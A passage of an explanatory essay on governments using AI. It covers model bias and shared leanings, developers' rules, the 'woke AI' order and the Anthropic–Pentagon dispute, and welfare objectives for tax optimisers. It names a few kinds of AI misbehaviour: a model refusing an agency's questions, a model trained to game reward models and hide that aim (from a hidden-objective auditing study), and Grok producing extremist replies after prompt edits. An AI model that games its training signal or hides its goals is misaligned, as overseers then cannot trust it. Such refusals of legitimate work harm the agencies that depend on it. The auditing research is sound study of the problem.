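The result is good evidence that the models were less noisy, but much weaker evidence about bias. Suppose five judges would give the same offender 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, and a model always gives the average of 6. If the right sentence is 6, the model is always right and the judges are wrong by 2.4 years on average. If the right sentence is 3, the judges are wrong by 3.4 years on average and the model by 3. The average always does at least as well as a judge picked at random would on average, but here it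 is double the right sentence every time. If judges are generally too hard on one ethnic group, a model that reproduces their average will be too hard on that group as well, and will score well on this test because of it.

Researchers have also measured political slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had about 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. The respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. Mazeika and colleagues applied their forced choices to 150 American policy proposals and found that most models clustered together and leaned left. They compared the models with simulated politicians. A language model answered as if it were Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump, so the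 politicians' results also reflect how that model portrays them.

The researchers also tried to correct the slant with a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, another language model played six Americans with profiles drawn from census data, and a small model was trained to match their votes. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent, and its political slant visibly shrank. A model's leanings can therefore be replaced, but here the replacements came from a second model's predictions of what citizens would say. The researchers also made each simulated citizen either a Democrat or a Republican, with equal chances, which leaves out everyone who is neither.

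None of these political tests compared the models with civil servants or measured whether a slant on policy questions affects decisions about individuals. A model whose answers favour generous benefits in an opinion test might still follow a strict benefits rule exactly, as GPT-4o did with precedent.

### One leaning in every office

If every office uses the same tool, such as a language model, any tendency it has towards harsh decisions affects every applicant, whereas the tendencies of separate officials partly cancel out.

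Let *s* be the typical size of a decision-maker's leaning, measured as a standard deviation, and *ρ* the correlation between any two decision-makers' leanings. The average leaning of *n* of them then has a standard deviation of

*s* × √[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*].

If 225 immigration judges had independent leanings (*ρ* = 0), those leanings would partly cancel out, and their average would be a fifteenth of *s*. With one model in every courtroom, *ρ* is 1 and the average leaning stays at *s*. Cancelling protects groups as a whole, but it doesn't help a Colombian who gets the stricter judge in Miami.

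Officials' leanings are not fully independent. Averaging over thousands of American offices did not cancel them out, and still left a reply gap between white-named and black-named senders. A model used in all those offices would improve matters for everyone at once if it lacked that shared prejudice, but would do equally widespread damage if it had a new one.

Buying models from several developers might restore little independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from competing companies, on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Their errors had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. If their leanings on public decisions were equally similar, with a correlation of 0.78, averaging the three models would shrink the typical leaning by only 8 percent, compared with 42 percent for three independent officials.

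Those correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. Two forecasters who gave even odds on every question would have perfectly correlated errors because they faced the same outcomes. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. But other evidence also suggests that the models are alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one popular set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' fitted utilities became more alike as the models got larger, and suspect the cause is that developers train them on much of the same text.

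No single office has much reason to worry about this. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately, even though all of them together would do better with noisier evaluators who judge independently. It also cites research showing that for many tasks, several equally accurate models disagree about particular people. If every office turns someone down, the reason may therefore be an arbitrary choice between models, made once by whoever signed the purchasing contract.

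### Searching for a planted objective

Most of these audits start from a guess about what to look for, such as sex, politics or nationality. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective without knowing in advance what it was. The researchers, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective.

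Researchers first trained a language model on documents describing fictional flaws in reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training. According to the documents, for example, reward models gave higher ratings to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit some of these flaws, and it put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. It also began to exploit flaws it had encountered only in the documents, so the training had produced a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly rate highly. More training taught it not to reveal this tendency when questioned.

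Four teams that didn't know the objective then had three days to investigate. Three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training documents, tried unusual prompts, and used a technique that picks out patterns of internal activity associated with recognisable ideas. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

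Outsiders found the concealed objective quickly, which is encouraging, but it was a single aim that the training documents spelled out. A bias against asylum seekers that grew out of millions of scattered sentences would leave no such document. The researchers also knew the right answer and could tell the teams when they had found it. Auditors of an ordinary commercial model would have no answer to check against, so they couldn't know whether they had found every bias.

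A ministry that rents a language model over the internet has about as much access as the fourth team. It could demand more access in the contract, or pay for an auditor whom the developer allows to inspect the model. Without either, it can still use Rickman's method on its own files, changing one fact about the applicant at a time, though it has to decide which facts are worth changing.

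## Who sets the values of the models that governments buy

An auditor who finds bias in a language model still has to find out who could remove it. If a council uses a model to summarise housing applications, the model's developer, the council and the clerk who types the question each influence the summary at a different layer. The last column of the table assumes a country with a freedom-of-information law and a right of appeal.

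| Layer | Who can change it | Who can see it | How an applicant could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | The developer's staff, and rarely anyone else | Hardly at all |
| The developer's written rules and later training | The developer | Anyone can read the rules if the developer publishes them, but not check the training | Complain to the developer, or take part if it consults the public |
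| System prompt | The developer, a reseller or the council | Whoever wrote it, unless they publish it | Request it, if the council holds a copy |
| Purchase contract | The council and the supplier, within the law | Both parties, and the public in part | Lobby councillors or legislators |
| The council's task instructions | The council's managers | The council's staff | Request them, or appeal against a decision that relied on them |
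| The clerk's question | The clerk | The clerk, and anyone with access to the logs | Appeal against the decision, if the council kept the log |

An applicant has the best chance of contesting the question a clerk puts to the model, which affects one family, and the least chance of contesting the training data, which affect every office that uses the model. A council also can't always correct the effects of training by changing the model's instructions. Instructing models to be neutral reduced their perceived political slant, but no rewording of the prompt made GPT-4o decide an appeal as the judges had.

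Developers also put filters around their models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the filters on Anthropic's Claude. In the commercial version, software monitors for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, the software only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Two agencies that both use Claude may therefore face different restrictions.

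### How fast a system prompt can change the answers

Retraining a model takes time, but anyone who can edit its system prompt can change its behaviour in minutes. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt for the version of the chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about baseball. Its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

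In early July, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt, instructing it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line, but later put most of the blame on other instructions, active for 16 hours, to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault. In the same month, the Pentagon awarded xAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each.

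Users noticed both changes because Grok posted in public. If a similar line told a benefits model to be sceptical of applicants, the only visible sign might be a slightly higher refusal rate, and it could take months for anyone to ask why.

### What two developers have written down

The system prompt works within rules that the developer has already trained into the model. OpenAI first published its rules, the *Model Spec*, in 2024, and Anthropic published its current rules, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026.

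OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Its own fundamental rules come first, followed by the instructions of the business or agency that builds on the model, and then the user's. Default behaviours come last, and instructions at the higher levels can change them. Anthropic also generally gives its own instructions the most weight, then those of the customer (the "operator") and then the user's, but it relies more on the model's judgment. Its model, Claude, may refuse a request from Anthropic itself that seems seriously wrong, but should not resist being corrected or shut down.

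In both systems, a government that buys the model has less authority over it than the developer. A ministry can tell the model to answer only questions about pensions, but it can't override the developer's firmest rules.

Anthropic's constitution directs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Such refusals would restore some of the protection lost when obedient software replaces officials who might refuse. But a company then defines what counts as illegitimate. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a special government version may not follow all of it.

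Anthropic and OpenAI have similar rules on politics. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues, much as a civil servant would. OpenAI wants its models to describe the significant views fairly, especially those that reliable evidence supports, and never to push an agenda of their own. Neither company wants its models to present false balance where the evidence is clear.

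Somebody has to decide which questions are contested. Suppose 60 percent of voters and 90 percent of economists oppose a tariff. A model could give both sides equal space, give the opponents 60 percent of the space, or report that the tariff is probably a mistake. People could defend any of these as neutral, and the developer chooses among them when it trains the model to prefer one kind of answer.

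### The order against "woke AI"

The United States government has tried to influence that choice as a customer. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful, to prioritise accuracy and scientific inquiry, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

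That exception gives suppliers some flexibility. They can comply with the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers inside it. If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. The order gives private citizens no right to enforce these rules in court.

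The government's main argument is that ideology makes models inaccurate. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. It says that the federal government should hesitate to regulate private models but must not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy. A buyer is entitled to ask for accuracy, and the worry about slant has some basis, since Americans of both parties have rated nearly all the leading models as left-leaning.

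But the order's definition of neutrality takes a political position, because it names one ideology and no other. It counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the DEI concepts that distort AI. In the experiment with emails to local offices, senders with black-sounding names got fewer replies than those with white-sounding names. A model that reported this finding and called it evidence of systemic racism might satisfy the order's first principle but break its second. Trump's own language about AI wasn't neutral either. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. Brookings, a think tank, asks what freedom from "ideological dogmas" would mean in practice.

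Defenders of the order can reply that somebody has to define neutrality, and an elected president has a better claim to do it than a software company. That is a good argument for letting the government set the objective, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the objective is neutral. The next president could keep the order and replace "DEI" with a dogma of the other side.

### What suppliers must show

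The president's budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, quotes the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". An agency must ask a supplier for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which says what customers may and may not do with the model
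- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

If the planned use warrants it, agencies can ask for more, including system prompts, bias test results, the types of answers that filters block, and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. They can also ask resellers what they have added to the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. It doesn't apply to national security systems, though the office encourages agencies to follow it there.

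The minimum list does not include the system prompt, which is what someone changed in Grok. The guidance requires agencies to give their own staff a way to report biased answers, but doesn't require one for the citizens those answers affect. Hickok (2026), in an article for the legal website Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

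The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, then drafted a standard contract clause in March 2026. Industry criticized it heavily, and a revised version in June still required models to follow the "unbiased AI principles". Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the revised clause (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

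The version that GSA issued on 28 September mostly drops the phrase, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, suppliers must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective. But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time. Suppliers have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, but Grok's offending instructions were active for less than a day.

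Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" and said they had been unworkable, both technically and in contracts. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* also quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. She wants the government to test for bias but doesn't know what "ideological content" means. She fears officials could use the phrase to reject suppliers whose views they dislike. The milder clause reduces that danger, but suppliers still have a reason to guess what the administration wants to hear, because the government can drop them at any moment.

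### When the supplier limits the government

The acceptable use policy, the first document on the budget office's list, was also the main issue in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. In this case Anthropic, the supplier, was trying to limit the government.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for these agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that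 existing law did not address.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. That month, according to the radio station WFMD, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed mainly about who was entitled to decide how the Pentagon used Claude.

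Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats seem hard to reconcile, because the first was based on the company being a security risk and the second on its being essential to national security.

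Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department and the health department began phasing out Claude, so civilian offices lost a tool because of an argument about weapons. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. The next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here".

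The restrictions behind the dispute were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's questions to Claude, enforce the policy by technical means, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, so a general who deliberately broke the rules might not have been caught. Michael, giving the Pentagon's side, told the court in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to phone them in real time to ask for an exception. The court found that the company had made no other attempt to restrict operational decisions.

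Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates a "supply chain risk" under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the law requires hostile intent | Yes | No |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon had acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
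| Result | Designation unlawful, with a permanent injunction against it | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

The California ruling also found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, but the Washington court rejected both claims. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Washington court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

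The courts also read the same evidence differently. The Washington majority relied partly on a case in which Claude had refused to answer questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California judge noted that the agency had been using the commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Steptoe reports that the majority also cited a claim that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The California judge treated it as undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection.

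In the Washington ruling, the majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has no access to the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A refusal learned in training does stay in the model wherever the buyer runs it, but this is true of every developer's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The majority's reasoning would let the Pentagon exclude almost any supplier whose model can refuse an order.

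Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He thinks the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. This is the government's strongest argument, because soldiers need to know before an operation whether their software will work, and voters didn't choose Amodei. But according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former national security officials who served under both parties warned the Washington court that developers will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can bring such a designation.

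The Pentagon could have satisfied Thayer's concern by buying from another company. Lin (2026), the California judge, had explicitly left it free to do so in a preliminary order in March. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A supplier's refusal is therefore a weak protection for citizens unless its competitors refuse too, and the Americans whom a surveillance program might target had no say in either company's terms. Congress could write both restrictions into law, so that they would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

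For now, Anthropic has won under one law and lost under the other. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the surviving designation as in force. In October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

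GSA has taken a milder position than the Pentagon on this point. Its March draft would have let civilian agencies use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", but GSA pulled back from that in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

### Asking the public to write the rules

A third possibility is that the public writes the rules, rather than the company or the government. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population by age, gender, income and region, what rules an AI model should follow. Participants could propose rules and vote on one another's proposals on Polis, an online platform. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

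Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and the researchers favoured statements that did well in every group. With two groups, and leaving out a small correction for statements with few votes, a statement's score is

*p*₁ × *p*₂,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each group that agree with it. A statement that 65 percent of both groups support scores 0.42. One that 90 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other support has the same average but scores only 0.36.

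The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's rules by about half. It put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each list and found the two models about equally capable and helpful. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test, but the two models had similar political leanings.

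Anthropic still made many of the decisions. The researchers chose whom to recruit, removed statements they considered irrelevant or hateful, merged similar ones and reworded them for training. Anthropic did not replace Claude's rules with the public's list, though it later added a principle on disability inspired by the experiment.

The method also works poorly for the questions a government most needs answered. One proposal would have had AI prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and another would have put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare. The groups disagreed about both, so neither was added to the list. An agency that ranks families for scarce housing has to take a position on that disagreement.

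In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with the rankings its *Model Spec* implied and turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI staff then decided which proposals to adopt, postpone or reject.

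## Experiments in writing a moral objective for public policy

Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public how a chatbot should answer people. A government that wanted software to design a whole policy, such as the income tax, would have to state its objective much more exactly. An optimiser is a program that searches for the option with the highest score, so somebody has to give it a formula that scores every possible result. A language model could be told to find "the best moral outcome", but its training would then determine what counted as best.

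A hypothetical country of two people, Ana and Ben, has three tax policies to choose from. One leaves Ana with an income of 10 and Ben with 90, another leaves them with 30 and 50, and a third leaves each with 38. The total shrinks as the incomes become more equal, because Ben works less when he keeps less of what he earns.

| Incomes (Ana, Ben) | Total income | Sum of logarithms | Income of the worst-off |
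|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 90) | **100** | 6.80 | 10 |
| (30, 50) | 80 | **7.31** | 30 |
| (38, 38) | 76 | 7.28 | **38** |

Each of the last three columns uses a different social welfare function, a formula that turns the outcomes of many people into one number so that a government can rank its policies. Each function ranks a different policy first.

Adding up incomes treats a coin as equally valuable whoever gets it. Changing Ana's and Ben's incomes from 30 and 50 to 10 and 90 is then an improvement, because Ben gains 40 and Ana loses only 20. By the same reasoning, incomes of 0 and 101 would be better than 50 each.

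With logarithms, an extra coin counts for less the richer its owner is. If Ana has 10 coins and Ben has 90, a coin for Ana counts nine times as much as a coin for Ben. Utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing, would use this formula if they thought doubling a person's income always raised their wellbeing by the same amount.

The last column reflects an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. By this standard, (38, 38) is better than (30, 50), although Ben loses 12 and Ana gains only 8. Equal incomes would still be better even if Ben had to give up a million for Ana to gain 1.

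A single formula covers all three. For each person with income *y*, calculate

*y*^(1 − *ε*) / (1 − *ε*),

or the logarithm of *y* if *ε* is 1, and add up the results. The number *ε* expresses how much the government dislikes inequality. At 0 the formula gives total income, and as *ε* grows, the ranking depends more and more on the worst-off person alone. For Ana and Ben, (10, 90) scores highest when *ε* is below about 0.53, (30, 50) when it is between 0.53 and 1.59, and (38, 38) above that. An official who entered 1.7 instead of 1.5 would change the country's tax policy. Research might tell the official how much happier an extra coin makes people at each income, but not how much Ana's happiness should count relative to Ben's.

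### A program that learns to set taxes

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, gave an optimiser control of the income tax in a small simulated economy. The workers, who are also programs, move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. The most skilled builders earn three times as much for a house as the least skilled. At the start of each of ten tax years, the optimiser sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

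The workers and the planner both learn by trial and error. The workers try to earn coins without too much effort, and the planner tries to raise a social welfare score. The learning is unstable because each side keeps adapting to the other. The researchers therefore first let the workers practise without taxes, then exposed them to widely varying tax rates before the planner began to optimise in earnest.

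*The AI Economist* compared the planner's taxes with a free market, a version of the US federal schedule, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez formula calculates tax rates from the spread of incomes and how much people cut their earnings when taxes rise. In a simple economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the building economy with four workers, the planner beat the Saez formula by 12 percent when the objective was equality multiplied by productivity, and by 8 percent when the objective was a weighted sum of the workers' wellbeing. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6 and 2 percent, according to the paper's 2021 preprint.

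The Saez formula did worse partly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a high tax on the best builder's income led the builder to buy less wood and stone, which reduced the earnings of the poorer workers who sold them. To give the formula a fair chance, the researchers tried many values for how strongly incomes respond to taxes and used the one that worked best, which was about 3. A standard estimate gave a value of about 0.87.

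Equality multiplied by productivity sounds like an even compromise, but it contains a strong view about who matters. Zheng and colleagues measure equality on a scale from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same, and productivity as the total number of coins. With *n* workers, a little algebra turns their product into

[2 / (*n* − 1)] × (the poorer worker's coins, added up over every pair of workers).

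With only two people, this product is twice the income of the worse-off one, so it ranks Ana and Ben's policies exactly as the worst-off rule does. With four workers, an extra coin adds 2 to the score if it goes to the poorest, 1.33 to the second-poorest, 0.67 to the third-poorest, and nothing to the richest. The product also ignores effort, so a tax that made everyone work twice as hard for slightly more money would raise the score.

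The other objective does count effort as a loss, but it weights workers by the inverse of their income, so a worker with 10 coins counts nine times as much as one with 90. The researchers call this utilitarian, though classical utilitarians give everyone's wellbeing the same weight.

The choice of objective also changed how existing taxes compared. The Saez formula always beat the US schedule on the wellbeing objective, but the US schedule often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. In those larger economies, the planner also set different taxes for each objective. Zheng and colleagues count the designer's freedom to choose any objective as one of their method's advantages.

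The results also depend on the researchers' model of behaviour. The simulated workers are rational and selfish and can't hide income from the planner, though they did learn to shift earnings between years to pay less tax. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises the same two reservations, that the ranking of the tax schedules depends on the social welfare function and on people not reacting in ways the simulation leaves out. Real taxpayers can also vote, and Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) doubt that voters would accept the rates set by the original study's planner. Their review, *Deep mechanism design*, which one of the AI Economist's creators co-wrote, reports rates above 50 percent at every income level and up to 80 percent for people on lower incomes.

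Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions are not meant for the real world. A follow-up project used the same approach to balance deaths from Covid-19 against jobs, which requires some exchange rate between the two. The project's paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), says it does not endorse using the learned policies for actual policymaking.

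More recent projects use a language model as the planner. In *TaxAgent* (2025), the model's taxes led to a better simulated outcome than the Saez formula. In *LLM Economist* (2025), the model's schedule raised social welfare by 93 percent over US tax rates, but a fine-tuned version of the Saez schedule raised it by 114 percent. The two projects used different simulations, so their results don't show which method is better. The gains in *LLM Economist* also depend on how the researchers defined social welfare. When they gave workers differing welfare weights, the model moved towards flatter rates in the middle brackets and a lower top rate.

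### A rule that wins votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a welfare formula by training a program to find a way of sharing money that people would vote for.

Groups of four people played an investment game online for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller amount, except in the equal version, where all four received 10. Each player privately chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a rule then determined each player's share.

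The researchers picked three rival rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. A player who puts in one coin gets only 0.4 back under this rule, so players earn more by keeping all their coins and sharing in what others contribute, and contributions fell as the game went on. The libertarian rule returns to each player 1.6 times what they put in, which encourages investment but preserves the rich player's advantage. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their own coins they put in, so someone who contributes 2 coins out of 4 gets as much as someone who contributes 5 out of 10.

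Training a program on live players would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues used records of earlier games to build simulated players that imitated how people contributed and voted. The program played huge numbers of games with them and adjusted its rule to win more of their votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other rules in a simulated tournament. New human players then tried the program's rule and a rival rule, one after the other, and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

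| Rival rule | Whom the rival paid | Votes for the program's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Everyone equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | Players in proportion to the coins they put in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | Players in proportion to the fraction of their coins they put in | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who were purely rational | Mainly the poorer players, when starting amounts were unequal | 57.2% |

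The winning rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it was harsher on free riders, returning almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. It combined a left-wing idea about unequal starting points with a right-wing idea about people who don't contribute their share.

The program's rule was less successful where inequality was greatest. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), the study's preprint, reports that when the three poorer players had 2 coins each, the rule won 162 of 372 votes (43.5 percent) against the liberal egalitarian rule. When the researchers combined these games with those in which the poorer players had 4 coins, they found no reliable difference between the two rules.

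The program also did better than people given the same task. The researchers trained 61 former players for up to an hour to share out the fund, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. When new players chose between the program's rule and these referees, the rule won 63.3 percent of the votes. The referees gave poorer players too little credit for contributing generously out of a small endowment. However, they had played only a few practice games, while the program had trained on millions.

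The program won votes mostly by giving people what paid them best. After voting, players answered questions about the two rules, and by far the best predictor of their vote was which rule they thought would make them better off. Some might have chosen differently if the researchers had asked which rule was just.

### Outvoted minorities

A program designed only to win a majority vote can produce rules that neglect the minority. Koster and colleagues raise this objection themselves, calling it the tyranny of the majority. They argue that it is less acute for the question they studied because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in their game, as in real economies. They concede that the method could favour a majority over a minority if governments used it more widely. Designers could add constraints to protect particular groups, much as the law does, though the researchers neither recommend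 nor reject this. They also say that they are not proposing "AI government", since people decide whether to adopt the rule the program produces.

The first part of the reply works for the poor only where they are the majority. The Dutch parents who lost their childcare benefit were few and mostly from migrant families, so it wouldn't have helped them. The rich player in the game could also hurt the others by withholding coins, which many minorities can't do. When the program trained on purely rational players neglected the rich player, that player soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up worse off. The majority therefore had a selfish reason to treat the rich player decently, but it has no such reason to look after someone with nothing to withhold. The rule that won the votes paid almost nothing to people who contributed little, which may be fair in a game where anyone can put in half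 their coins, but would be cruel to someone too ill to work.

Constraints could prevent this, but somebody would have to decide which groups to protect and how much of the majority's gain to give up for them. Those decisions are part of the objective that the vote was supposed to supply.

Koster and colleagues also kept some control by choosing the rival rules. A newer method from Tacchetti and colleagues, HCMD-zero, removes that choice. It starts with a rule that shares out the fund at random. People play it twice and vote for the round they preferred, the program learns from their votes, and new players try the next version. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong rivals designed by people.

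Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still decide whose votes to collect and how to combine them. They add that people who know a program is learning from their behaviour might try to steer it, and that counting votes leaves out deliberation, institutions and elected leaders. Developers face the same choices when they train language models on human ratings. Halpern and Micha (2026) survey that research in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and treat different ways of collecting and combining people's judgments as encoding different moral objectives.

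### The argument that no objective is neutral

Both experiments illustrate a general argument against the idea that software could pursue the public good without taking sides:

1. An optimiser needs an objective that ranks outcomes.
2. Any ranking detailed enough to guide policy settles trade-offs on which people disagree.
3. A person or a procedure has to choose the ranking.
4. So no objective is neutral.

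Dropping the first premise's demand for a full ranking would not let the program choose among Ana and Ben's three policies. The program could instead reject a policy only if an available alternative would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Economists call the remaining policies Pareto-optimal, and *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes falling back on them as a common way around disagreement. All three of Ana and Ben's policies are Pareto-optimal, since any move between them makes one person richer and the other poorer, so the program would return all three to the government.

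The second premise is an observation about politics, and it has exceptions. Hardly anyone would object to a policy that raised both incomes equally, for example, but governments can recognise that such a policy is good without an optimiser. Decisions about taxes, bail and fraud checks nearly always help some people at the expense of others.

People can disagree about a question that has a right answer, and perhaps the true moral theory sets *ε* at 1.2. An objective that used this value would then be correct, but it still wouldn't be neutral, because it would overrule everyone who held another view. The lack of a neutral objective also doesn't make all objectives equally good. A formula that counted only Ben's income would be much harder to defend than any of the three in the table.

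The third premise allows a procedure or a person to set the objective, because a designer can let other people decide. Somebody still has to design the procedure. Koster and colleagues wanted to spare researchers from choosing an objective, but they chose to use majority rule, a sample of online workers and a game.

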